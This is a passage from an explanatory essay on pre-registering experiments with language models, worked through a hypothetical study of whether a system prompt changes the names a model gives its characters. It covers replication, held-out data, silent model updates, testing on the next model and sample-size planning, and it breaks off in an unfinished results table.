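How well their remedies work depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the name researcher tries all twelve batches, then publishes her code, her five names and only the batch with the largest gap, 37 hits against 13. A reader who runs the code on her saved stories will get the same counts, unless the researcher made an arithmetic error. But if the gap was luck, a reader who spends $2 on 200 new stories and counts the same names will get about 25 against 25. Horton and colleagues are right in that case, because a cheap rerun exposes the false result whether or not the researcher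 registered anything.

But the gap might be real for one checkpoint, wording and temperature, and absent from the other eleven combinations. Every rerun of that one combination would then give about 37 against 13, and readers who didn't see the eleven unreported batches would wrongly conclude that prompt A usually changes the names. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that a result can look reproducible in this way even though the researcher chose the configuration because it gave that result. They propose running the registered test on a model that has not been released yet.

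Reruns also depend on someone being willing to do them, and Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will test alternative specifications. The checkpoint may be gone by the time they try, as has already happened to the GPT-3 models in the first version of Horton's paper.

Pre-registration can also leave earlier exploration unreported. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue by Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), the sceptic points out that researchers can explore first and then register only what worked. If the name researcher registers the finding from the best of her twelve batches and tests it on new stories, she has guarded against a lucky result, but readers still won't know about the other eleven batches. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. She could lie, but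 if she had to publish her log, she would have to falsify that too.

Horton and colleagues have another reason to worry less than the name researcher should. They use simulations mainly to find ideas worth testing on people, and they say the results still need confirming with human data, which should expose any false leads. The name researcher's claim is about the model itself, so it won't be tested later unless she or someone else chooses to do so.

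### Evidence from psychology

Nobody has yet compared a large set of registered studies of language models with unregistered ones, so the best evidence on whether pre-registration changes published results comes from research on people. Only 36% of the Open Science Collaboration's replications gave significant results, which shows what can happen when researchers choose their analyses freely and journals prefer positive results. But a replication of a true finding can fail because its sample is too small or its participants differ from the original ones, so 36% isn't the share of original findings that were true. The project also didn't compare registered studies with unregistered ones, so it isn't evidence that registration solves the problem.

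Scheel and colleagues (2021), whom Vaccaro cites, make a more direct comparison. They found a smaller share of positive results in registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, than in ordinary psychology papers. Supporters of registration predicted a difference in this direction, but registration may not be the only cause. Journals that accept a study in advance can't reject it for a disappointing result, which would lower the share of positive results even if no researcher ever adjusted an analysis. Researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt. On the other hand, if some researchers explore first and register only what worked, as Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic fears, the comparison understates the effect of honest registration. A researcher who only posts a plan on a public site gets neither advance review nor a promise of publication, so she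 shouldn't expect the same effect.

The percentages may not apply to language models, but replications are easier to interpret with models than with people. A psychologist can't return to the same participants as they were before the first study, but the name researcher can draw new stories from the same checkpoint for as long as it is available. If the gap disappears in a large enough new sample, she can't easily attribute that to a change in the population.

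### Stop, explore further or run a test

Although each test requires few resources, testing every pattern that anyone notices will lead researchers to confirm some false ones. Suppose researchers test 100 hunches, of which 10 are true, with tests that detect 80% of real effects and wrongly pass 5% of false ones. On average, they will confirm 8 true hunches and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of their confirmed findings will be wrong. If 50 of the 100 hunches had been true, only about 6% of the confirmed findings would be wrong. Dropping weak ideas before testing therefore helps, as does keeping a record of every test, including those that failed.

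It is reasonable to stop without running a replication when a permutation test that repeats the selection gives a high p-value and there is no other reason to expect the pattern. It also makes sense to stop if neither result of the replication would change what anyone believes or does. The researcher can still mention the count as something she saw, or leave it in her log.

She should explore further if she can't yet say what would count as a hit, or if she keeps changing which prompts the claim covers. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic cites a 2019 study by Pires and colleagues, who examined how the language model multilingual BERT carried knowledge from one language to another. They could hardly have listed in advance which differences between languages would matter. She can use as many outputs as she likes while exploring, as long as she doesn't later use any of them as test data.

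A confirmatory test is worth running once the researcher can write down the claim, the names and the prompts, and would accept a result that contradicts her claim. She also needs a checkpoint that will stay available until she finishes, and enough money for a sample that could show whether the claim holds.

In her case the considerations conflict. The permutation test gave a high p-value, and she thought of a reason for the pattern only after seeing the names. But she can already state the claim exactly, a new batch of 200 stories would cost about $2, and she wants to tell others that the system prompt changes the names. She decides to run the test and makes no further changes to the five names.

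## Writing the pre-registration

The five names on the researcher's list are Elena, Silas, Maren, Tobias and Iris. To register her test, she can use AsPredicted, a website with a short form designed for experiments on people. The form has eight fields, which Van Miltenburg and colleagues reprint: whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the dependent variable (the quantity she will measure), the conditions (what differs between the groups she compares), the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size, and anything else. Thomas and colleagues adapted these fields for language models.

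### Filling in the form

Three of the fields are easy to answer too vaguely.

| Field | Vague answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Prompt A changes the names that the model gives its characters. | In new stories from this checkpoint, the five listed names will score more hits under prompt A than under prompt B. |
| Dependent variable | How often the distinctive names appear. | A story scores one hit for each listed name that occurs in it at least once, by the attached matching rules. The measure is hits per 100 valid stories under A, minus the same figure under B. |
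| Exclusions | I will remove defective stories. | A story is invalid if it is empty, is a refusal or stops mid-sentence. I will repeat the request once with the same settings. If the second attempt is also invalid, I will drop it and report how many I dropped under each prompt. If more than 10% are still invalid under either prompt, I will draw no conclusion. |

Almost any result would fit the vague hypothesis. Even if the prompts make no difference, some set of five names will probably get about 24 more hits under A than under B in 200 new stories, and she could present that set as the change she predicted. The usable answer specifies both the list and the direction, so she can't switch to other names or claim success if the listed names get more hits under B.

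The exclusion rule matters most when one prompt causes more refusals than the other. Suppose completed stories contain 25 hits per 100 under both prompts, but the model refuses 20 of 100 requests under B. If she counts the refusals as stories without hits, B scores 20 and A leads by 5, although the names are equally common. Dividing by the number of valid stories removes that gap. The 10% limit is for cases where so many stories are missing that the rest may be unusual. Thomas and colleagues recommend such a limit, and in their own study they discarded a model if more than 50% of its outputs were invalid.

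Her answers to the other five fields are mostly a matter of copying from her log.

| Field | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Data collected? | No new stories exist. I have read 200 stories made under the same prompts, and the test will not use them. |
| Conditions | Checkpoint: examplemodel-2026-06-15. User prompt: "Write a short story". System prompt A: "You are a novelist with a distinctive voice." System prompt B: "You are a helpful assistant." Temperature 1, at most 2,000 tokens, a fresh conversation each time, requests alternating between A and B. |
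| Analyses | One permutation test. I will shuffle the A and B labels among the new stories 9,999 times, keep the five names fixed, and count the shuffles in which A leads by at least as much as in the real data. |
| Sample size | The same number of requests under each prompt, with no additions once I have seen any counts. |
| Other | Before this I made 234 requests to one checkpoint. I tried two wordings and two temperatures, counted mentions before I counted stories, and cut the list from ten names to five. A permutation test that repeated my selection of names gave a p-value of about 0.6. |

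Before submitting the form, she has to complete two entries: the number of requests, and the ranges of the gap that will count for her claim, against it, or as inconclusive. Both depend on a sample size calculation.

The permutation test keeps the five names fixed this time. They were chosen without using the new stories, so the test does not need to repeat the selection.

The requests alternate between A and B so that a change by the provider halfway through affects both prompts equally. Because the provider may make such changes, Vaccaro also recommends recording the access date and the version of the provider's interface, even when the checkpoint has a dated name. She asks researchers who run a downloadable model on their own computers to record any quantization (rounding the model's internal numbers to save memory) and the checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes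 if the file does.

The last field includes the p-value of 0.6, which weakens the researcher's case. It means the exploratory stories gave little reason to expect a difference, so readers should be more cautious about a narrow success in the new stories.

### Rules for matching names

Counting names looks mechanical, but there are several ways to do it. Suppose the new stories give 25 hits under each prompt. The researcher then notices six characters called Elara and five called Toby, all under A. If she decides that Elara is a form of Elena and that Toby is short for Tobias, the tie becomes a lead of 11. She therefore attaches these rules to the registration:

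- **Whole words.** The search looks for the exact name with a capital letter. "Elena's" counts and "Helena" doesn't.
- **Spelling variants.** Elina counts as Elena, as it did in the exploratory count. No other variant or nickname counts.
- **Surnames.** A listed name counts wherever it occurs, so "Mr Tobias" is a hit.
- **Repeats.** A name scores once per story, however often it occurs. A story that contains both Silas and Iris scores two.
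- **Names from the prompt.** The test can't use a prompt that contains a listed name, or one that asks for a new version of an existing story.

The last rule has no effect on "Write a short story", but it would matter if she added other prompts. "Write about a girl called Iris" would produce hits because the model followed an instruction. A request to retell George Eliot's novel about a weaver could also produce hits for the weaver's name, Silas Marner, without naming him.

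Some of these rules will produce errors. "Iris" at the start of a sentence might refer to a flower, and a prompt that asks for a distinctive voice might make the stories mention flowers more often. A human reader or a second model could tell a flower from a character, but the researcher would also have to specify in advance how to make that judgement. Every capitalised "Iris" in the 200 old stories was a person, so she keeps the simple search.

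She can test the rules on the old stories as much as she likes. The script should find 37 hits under A and 13 under B. If it doesn't, she can correct it before any new stories exist. She can then attach the final version to the form.

### A short form or a long one

Vaccaro's template covers more than the eight fields do. A researcher who uses it also reports the history of piloting, labels each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, and states whether she will share the raw outputs and code. If a second model scores the outputs, she must also fix that model's version and prompt and state how she will handle any outputs it refuses to score.

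In a separate section for robustness checks, the researcher lists every prompt, model and setting she will try and promises to report all of them. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can also register a large set of specifications and a rule for combining the results. For example, the name researcher could register all twelve of her possible batches and commit to reporting the median gap. That would support a broader claim than a test of one batch, and she couldn't pick the best of the twelve afterwards.

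Thomas and colleagues wrote their version for a different kind of study, in which the researcher commits to running her test on the first suitable model released after she registers. Most of what they add is therefore about which models qualify. They want the criteria to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release is eligible. They don't ask for the history of piloting, which matters less when nobody could have piloted the study on the model used for the final test.

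For a one-person study with one model and one measure, the eight fields are the better starting point. The researcher can complete them in an afternoon, and a reader can check them against the finished report in a few minutes. Because her checkpoint already exists, she should add two things from Vaccaro's template: the history of piloting and a statement that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro's full template is worth the extra work when a study compares several models or uses a model as a judge, because both add choices that the eight fields might not cover.

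### Staged designs

Sometimes a researcher can't settle every detail without trying the method first. Vaccaro's template allows a staged design, in which the researcher registers the first step and the rules that determine the later ones. In one of Vaccaro's examples, if a model answers fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly, the researcher gives the model 500 more tokens of context. If it answers more than 90% correctly, the researcher switches to harder questions from a backup set.

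The name researcher doesn't know whether 2,000 tokens will be enough for every story. She could register a first stage in which she generates 20 stories under each prompt and raises the limit to 4,000 tokens for both prompts if more than two of the 40 stop mid-sentence. She would look only at how the stories end, and leave all 40 out of the test.

That rule is safe because it doesn't depend on the names. A rule that depends on the result needs more care, even if she writes it in advance. Suppose she plans to test the gap halfway through, stop if p is below 0.05, and otherwise collect the rest of the data and test again. If there is no real difference, she has two chances of a false positive, and the overall risk rises from 5% to about 8%. To keep it at 5%, she would have to register a stricter threshold for each test.

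### A registration from 2023

In April 2023, a blogger posted a pre-registration on the online forum LessWrong. *Early Results*, an earlier exploratory post by the same blogger, reported that a model given lists of false equations completed the next one falsely at most 38 times in 100. In the new study, GPT-3.5 would answer easy questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, after a conversation in which it seemed to have answered up to ten questions wrongly. The blogger predicted that more false answers in the conversation would lead the model to give more new ones, and that this effect would be stronger if the system prompt described the model as highly intelligent.

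The registration fixed the checkpoint, the temperature, the exact wording of ten system prompts, the number of requests and six statistical analyses. It left two important decisions open. Five of the analyses applied to each of the ten prompts separately, making 50 tests, but there was no rule for how many had to succeed. If more than 10% of the answers were in the wrong format, the author promised only to "consider excluding" data.

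Both gaps affected the first write-up, *Research Report*. For one combination of system prompt and earlier answers, 18 of 100 replies were in the wrong format. The author kept them because no combination had exceeded 20%, a limit that wasn't in the registration. On the main question, the author concluded that false earlier answers had a small effect under some prompts and none under others. The model never gave more than 14% false answers, except under the prompt that told it to answer incorrectly.

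*i was wrong simulator theory is real* describes a bug that the author then found. Chat software labels each message by its source. According to the registration, the earlier false answers should have been labelled as the model's own replies, but the code had labelled them as system messages. With the labels corrected, the first prediction held. *research report incorrectness cascades corrected* reports that, under seven of the ten prompts, the model answered falsely about 70% of the time after ten earlier false answers. The second prediction still had no support.

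The registration was useful here because it specified the labels. Without it, a sceptic could have suspected that the author had labelled the messages two ways and kept the more exciting result. The corrected study used the same six analyses, so a change of statistical method can't explain the reversal. But the registration didn't prevent the bug. The first results had puzzled the author, and a researcher who looks for errors only when a result surprises her will miss errors that produce the result she expected. The name researcher can reduce that risk by comparing one saved request with the registered prompts and settings before she generates the rest.

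Before finding the bug, the author had registered a follow-up, which asked the model to mark statements as true or false instead of choosing between two words. *Study 1b Pre-registration* has this equation for the share of false answers:

Y = A + B·X + C·Q + D·X·Q

X is the number of earlier false answers, and Q is 1 for the new true/false format and 0 for the old one. C is the difference between the formats when there are no earlier false answers, and D is how much faster false answers increase with X under the new format. The author predicted more false answers and a "much stronger effect" under the new format, so C and D should both be positive. By mistake, the decision rule counted negative values as support. The author also didn't define "much stronger", and half the comparison came from data the author had already analysed.

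*Study 1b this one weird trick does not cause incorrectness* acknowledges the sign error and adds an unregistered test, because C alone couldn't show which format produced more false answers overall. The author later asked readers to treat the study as retracted, since the same bug had affected its data. Readers can follow all of this because the original plan is public. The author could have caught the wrong sign beforehand by applying the decision rule to made-up data in which the predictions were true. The name researcher can do the same with invented counts, such as 40 hits under A and 10 under B.

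### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

A registration can be detailed and still fail to constrain a study if it omits the published analysis. In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how to make psychology findings more reliable. They studied 16 new findings using pre-registration, large samples and open methods. According to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, they put the replication rate at 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. They presented this as evidence that the practices work. Their *Retraction Note* appeared in the same journal in September 2024.

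Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, compared the paper with its registration and couldn't find the analysis behind the title. Their critique led to an investigation of more than seven months, as Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, recounts. The journal's notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, lists four kinds of problem:

- The authors had been insufficiently transparent about the hypotheses and predictions that the project was designed to test, and had misstated them.
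- They had not registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper stated that they had.
- They had chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".
- They had reported the data and analyses incompletely.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence that pre-registration helps replication, but it doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that pre-registration makes no difference. It also shows that experience with the method isn't enough to prevent the problem, since Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework, was a co-author. In a small study, the researcher can make the comparison easy by copying each registered field into her report and writing what she did beside it.

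### Can a registration be gamed?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing stops a dishonest researcher from registering a study she has already run, or from filing several registrations. Both are easier with language models than with people, because she can run an experiment in a few hours and register it the same day. She could also file two private registrations, one predicting more hits under A and the other more under B, and publish whichever comes true. If each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, her risk of a false positive doubles to 10%.

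Making each registration public immediately prevents Vaccaro from hiding one that fails, at least if she uses her own name. Her statement that data collection hasn't begun is only a promise, but it means she would have to lie explicitly to conceal an early start, rather than just not mention it. Raw replies with time stamps make that lie harder to maintain, particularly if the provider keeps its own record of her requests.

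A researcher can also game pre-registration without lying about dates, by registering only the configuration that gave her the result she wanted. If that configuration reliably misleads, new data won't expose the problem. Thomas and colleagues' rule about the next model addresses this, because nobody can tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet.

Thomas and colleagues tested the rule on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared pairs of daily food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on each model and noted which ones produced a false result. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.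 Seven configurations had produced a false result on the last model before the registration, and only one of those seven did so on Grok 4.20.

Across all 20 models, the next release blocked the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then considered a researcher who registers either the configuration with the highest rate on the current model or the one that has worked most often so far. The rule still blocked at least 60% of those attempts, so up to 40% could succeed.

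Luck probably explains much of the diary figures. Thomas and colleagues counted a false result whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach that level 31% of the time and fail to repeat it 69% of the time, close to the 73% they observed. Testing new outputs from the same model might therefore have ruled out many of the same false results. The prospective test is also small, and they disclose that its starting point, GPT-5.4, wasn't among the pilot models listed in their registration. That choice makes little difference, though, because they also report five false results for the model before it, GPT-5.3 Chat, and none of those recurred on Grok 4.20.

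Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited about two weeks on average for the next eligible model to be released. But the name researcher's claim is about one existing checkpoint, so a result from a different model can't confirm or refute it. Her readers have to rely on her log and her word that no new stories existed when she registered, though they can rerun the test if they doubt her.

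## Choosing what to hold out

The researcher plans to test her five names on new stories from the same checkpoint under the same prompts. If she held out other material instead, a success would support a different claim. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on models, unlike most machine learning benchmarks, have no ready-made test set, so each researcher has to decide what to hold out. A good rule is that the held-out data should differ from the exploratory data in every respect that the claim treats as unimportant. The researcher needs other requests if she claims that the gap appears whatever story the user asks for, and other models if she claims that it appears in language models in general.

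### What a success would rule out

The options in this table run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Held-out data | What a success makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An untouched half of the existing stories | The names recurred by coincidence in the half she read | Something unusual affected the whole batch |
| New stories, same prompts and checkpoint | A temporary fault affected the first batch | The gap depends on this one request |
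| New prompts | The gap depends on one wording | The gap is a quirk of this checkpoint |
| Another checkpoint of the same model | The gap is a quirk of one version | It is a habit of one company's models |
| Another company's model | It comes from one company's training | It comes from the English text that most models learn from |
| Another language | It is specific to English | Her script or her judgement produced it |
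| An independent team | She made an error or an undisclosed choice | The design has a flaw that both teams share |

The researcher has read all 200 stories, so she has no untouched half to hold out. If she had set aside half of them unread, she would have had 50 stories per prompt to explore. With no real difference between the prompts, the five most skewed names in that half would lead by about 21 hits to 4, by the same approximation that gave 37 to 13 for the full set. The smaller sample would have produced a more striking false lead, and she would have had only about 25 hits in the other half to test it with. When a new batch costs $2, splitting the old one makes little sense. Splitting is the right choice for data that nobody can regenerate, such as conversations with real users. The split should be random and made before anyone reads the data. If the claim covers new prompts, all the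 outputs from one prompt should go into the same half, or that prompt's quirks will turn up in both.

New outputs from the same prompts show whether a result depended on one lucky run. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. Because GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, the researchers ran the whole task three times to see how much the results varied. The success rate was close to 96% each time, so the result was stable for those 43 requirements, but the reruns couldn't show how well GPT-5 would do on others.

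To find out whether her gap extends beyond "Write a short story", the researcher needs requests that she didn't choose with the names in mind. She could take twenty from a published list, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the names to write them. Each request, not each story, would then count as one observation. If she wants to claim that asking for a novelist's voice changes the names, she should also vary the system prompts, because she has tried only one sentence that asks for it. If she adds other models, she should list them in advance and report them all, as Vaccaro's template requires for robustness checks.

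A test in another language is harder to interpret. Tobias and Maren are ordinary names in German, so a German story could contain them for reasons unrelated to prompt A. If the five names weren't the most common in the German stories, the model might still reuse a different set in German. A list-free measure, a statistic computed from all the names in the stories rather than from a chosen list, would work better.

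An independent team can repeat any of these tests, and the value of the repeat depends on how much of the work the team does itself. The blogger whose code mislabelled earlier answers would have got the same wrong result by rerunning it. Someone else who wrote new code from the registration would probably have exposed the bug. But even a fully independent team can't show that the gap extends to other requests or checkpoints if it uses the same request and checkpoint.

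### Why a rerun at temperature 0 tests almost nothing

At temperature 0, a second run of the same prompt mostly produces the same text. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models. At temperature 0, there were 24% as many distinct answers as runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% as many for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, the figure was about 99% for both. She counted any change of wording as a distinct answer, so the answers that differed at temperature 0 may still have had the same substance. After Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that the number of other users' requests couldn't affect the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman were identical.

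Suppose the name researcher sets the temperature to 0 and gets a story about Elena under prompt A and one about Clara under prompt B. If she runs each prompt 100 times, she may count 100 hits against 0 and calculate a tiny p-value. But she has only one story per prompt, plus 99 copies of each. Small differences between the copies add little evidence, because a story usually names its main character early and keeps the name.

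If the rerun gives a different name, that isn't good evidence against her claim either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses can change with the number or version of the graphics processors, even when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Temperature 0 can still be useful with many different prompts, since each one supplies a new observation. But the result would describe the model's most likely choices, not how often it uses a name at temperature 1.

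### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Held-out data protect against luck only if the researcher's choices don't depend on them. Suppose she generates 200 new stories and, before testing her list, checks which names lean towards A in them. She then changes the list to the five names with the largest leads in the old stories, counting only names that lean towards A in both batches. She tests this revised list on the new stories.

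If the prompts make no difference, each name on the revised list will still lead by about 2.8 hits in the held-out stories, because she has dropped every name that didn't lead there. The five names together will score about 32 hits against 18, and her registered test will give a p-value of about 0.03. More than half of such tests would come out below 0.05, instead of 5%, even though she looked at the held-out stories only once before the test, and only to see which names led.

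Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated the same mistake on a larger scale. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half the records. Their imaginary analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined up to 500 of them to predict the label. No method could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half.

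They also proposed a remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data. She sends a question, such as what share of stories contain Elena, to a program that computes the answer in both the exploratory and held-out halves. If the two answers are close, the program returns the exploratory one, so she learns little about the held-out half beyond the fact that it agrees. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning answers.

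The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of disagreements it can handle grows only with the square of that size. In the simulation, it kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later alternative that returns only yes or no and can test a wider range of hypotheses.

The guarantee needs more data than a small study has. For ten questions, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula of Dwork and colleagues gives about 530 held-out records, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The name researcher would find it easier to generate a new batch each time she revises her list. She must still report every attempt, because each one is another chance of a lucky result.

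### When the model changes or disappears

New stories test the original claim only if the provider is still running the same checkpoint. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies disclose about changes to the models they offer. All nine used dated or versioned names. Five documented a name that stays attached to one fixed version, and only two published a list of which version each short name currently points to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that they were using the model described in the company's published evaluations.

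That study measured disclosure rather than how often models change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for the changes themselves. Its researchers requested a single token every hour from each of 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers run models, and tracked the token's probabilities for more than four months. This method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. They concluded that undisclosed changes were "pervasive" among both open and closed models.

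Nine changes were detected across 14 endpoints on the hosting service Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 17% chance of changing in the month between an exploration and its replication. Many of those changes might not affect names. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several kinds of change, from further training to a new system prompt, and some could matter much more than others.

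If the gap disappeared, the researcher couldn't tell whether the original gap was luck or the model had been silently updated. Alternating the requests between A and B keeps the comparison fair within the new batch, but it doesn't show that the same model wrote both batches. She can reduce the risk by generating the test stories soon after registering. She can also check how often the other 35 names appear in the old and new stories, since a broad shift would suggest a different model. With an open model, she can avoid the problem by keeping the model file and running it herself.

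If the company retires the checkpoint first, the researcher can use only outputs that already exist. Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive all inputs and outputs for proprietary models, and any part of an archive that is still unread can serve as held-out data. For another $2, the name researcher could have generated 200 extra stories at the start and left them unread. She would then have to disclose in her registration that the test data already existed, and readers would have to trust her that she hadn't looked.

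### Testing on the next model

Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol for studies that use a model to label data. The researcher registers a test, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Their evaluation used the peer reviews from 2020 and the pairs of food diaries. The 11 configurations included leading instructions, worked examples, a temperature of 2, and batches of ten items in a single prompt. For the reviews, a result counted as false if a model labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. Across both datasets, almost three-quarters of the false results failed to recur on the next model.

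The researchers also tested whether switching models would hide real effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day was truly lower in calories in a share of pairs that varied from 55% to 95%. They then measured how often an effect that one model detected was also detected by the next, and compared this with how often a second measurement on the same model detected it again. The confidence intervals overlapped at every strength of effect. They took this to mean that switching models caused no detectable loss of power, although overlapping intervals can't rule out a small loss.

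The wait for a new model is usually short, with a median of 10.3 days in the period Thomas and colleagues studied. They also considered whether a researcher could skip the registration and use a newer model instead. She could still search for a configuration that gave a false result on that model, and at least one such configuration existed for four of the six models released after their registration.

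#### How much of the effect is luck?

The review task gives the better evidence for the protocol. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the reviews one at a time, it labelled none of the 100 as AI-written in any of eight configurations. When it saw them in batches of ten, it labelled between 11% and 13% as AI-written in all three. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck, so a rerun on Sonnet 4.6 would probably have reproduced it. But the next models to give valid answers in the batched configurations labelled none of the reviews as AI-written, which exposed the result as false.

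The diary task is much less clear, because its threshold is only 53% and about 69% of the false results would fail to recur if the models were only guessing. Thomas and colleagues say a result needs to reach 59% for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. Only two of the 184 valid diary results did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Neither is a whole-number percentage, so both rest on fewer than 100 valid answers, and the lower one, at 59.09%, would narrowly miss significance.

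These comparisons with chance are calculated from percentages published by Thomas and colleagues, who don't make the comparisons themselves. A false diary result on one model was of almost no use for predicting the result on the next. Of all 184 results, 24% reached the threshold, and after one model had reached it, the next model did so with the same configuration in 27% of cases. For the reviews, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some of those false results carried over from model to model.

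The 69% is only a rough guide, however, because every model judged the same 100 diary pairs, so the results were probably not independent. If the models had guessed independently, about 57 of the 184 results would have been 53% or higher, and about eight would have been 59% or higher. The actual numbers were 44 and two. The results were closer together than independent guesses would have been, as one would expect if the models often agreed about which day had fewer calories.

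Two of the configurations used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. That setting should have no effect at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a rerun can change. Eight models reached 53% in at least one of the two, but only four did in both. That is more agreement than independent guesses would give, but it also means that tiny differences between runs could move a result across the threshold.

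The diary figures therefore can't show how much protection came from changing the model. Thomas and colleagues could find out by retesting each false result on new diary pairs with the same model, then comparing the failures with those on the next model. Their registered run, which blocked six of seven false results, doesn't answer the question either. All but one of the seven were diary results between 53% and 56%, and the 95% interval for the blocking rate is wide, from about 49% to 97%.

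#### What a failure on the next model means

A claim about language models in general predicts something about the next model. Suppose the name researcher says that prompt A favours her five names in 80% of models, and a sceptic says 20%. If the names don't lead in a large test on the next model, that result had a probability of about 20% on her view and 80% on the sceptic's, so it supports the sceptic by four to one. A few more failures would make her claim very hard to defend.

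If she claims only that examplemodel-2026-06-15 favours the names, the same failure gives her little reason to change her mind. The names a model favours can change between releases, so the next model might lack the gap whether or not it was real in hers. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about the reviews, but it did label more of them as AI-written in batches, and later models' behaviour doesn't change that.

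The finding about retained power doesn't remove this problem. Thomas and colleagues put the real effects into the diaries, where any model that could estimate calories might detect them, whereas the name researcher's effect, if it exists, is in the model being studied. The next-model protocol suits claims about models in general and studies that use models to measure something else. For a claim about one checkpoint, it can test only whether the pattern extends to another model.

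She can learn more from running both tests than from either alone. If the names don't lead in enough new stories from her original checkpoint, the first gap was probably luck. If they lead there but not in the next model, the gap is real but may be limited to one version. If she tested only the next model and found no gap, she wouldn't know whether the first gap was luck or was limited to one version.

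She therefore keeps the test she wrote into her form, which uses the same prompts and checkpoint but new stories. If the names lead again, she can report that result for "Write a short story" and this checkpoint. Before claiming anything about other requests or later models, she will register a separate test with a colleague's list of prompts and a rule for choosing the next model.

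## Sample size and analysis of the replication

The researcher still has to add the number of requests and the decision rule to her form. Before working them out, she simplifies her measure to the number of stories that contain at least one listed name. She had planned to count every listed name, so a story with both Silas and Iris would have scored two hits. But the model generates the second name with the first already in its context, so the two hits aren't independent. She can still change the measure because she hasn't submitted the form and no new stories exist. In the old stories, 34 of 100 under A and 12 of 100 under B contain a listed name, a gap of 22 percentage points.

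### How many stories to generate

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the true shares of stories with a listed name are p_A and p_B, the number of stories she needs under each prompt is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps need large samples. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that does this calculation.

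| True shares under A and B | Gap in points | Stories per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 34% and 12% | 22 | 54 |
| 30% and 15% | 15 | 118 |
| 22.5% and 15% | 7.5 | 421 |

The top row uses the exploratory result unadjusted, which would be a mistake because she chose the names for their lead in those same stories. She should plan for a smaller gap. If she assumed a gap of 15 points and generated 120 stories per prompt, but the true gap was 7.5 points, she would have only a 32% chance of detecting it.

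It is harder to say how far to shrink the observed gap. Effects in the Open Science Collaboration's replications were about half the original size, which would suggest 11 points here. But her permutation test gave a p-value of 0.6, so the best estimate of the real gap may be close to zero, and no sample is large enough to detect a gap of zero. She therefore plans around the smallest effect of interest, the smallest gap that would matter to her if it were real. She chooses 7.5 points, or about one extra story in 13, because she wouldn't bother to tell anyone about a smaller gap. That requires 420 stories per prompt, which would cost $8.40 total.

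### Supported, contradicted or inconclusive

Vaccaro's template asks for the decision rule in advance and suggests that it could include a minimum effect size. The name researcher bases hers on the 95% confidence interval for the gap, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 × √{[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n}, using the shares in the new stories:

- If the upper end is below 7.5 points, the result contradicts her claim, because any gap is too small to interest her.
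- If the upper end is at least 7.5 and the lower end is above zero, the result supports her claim.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

Here is one result of each kind, with 420 stories under each prompt.

| Stories with a listed name, A and B | Gap in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
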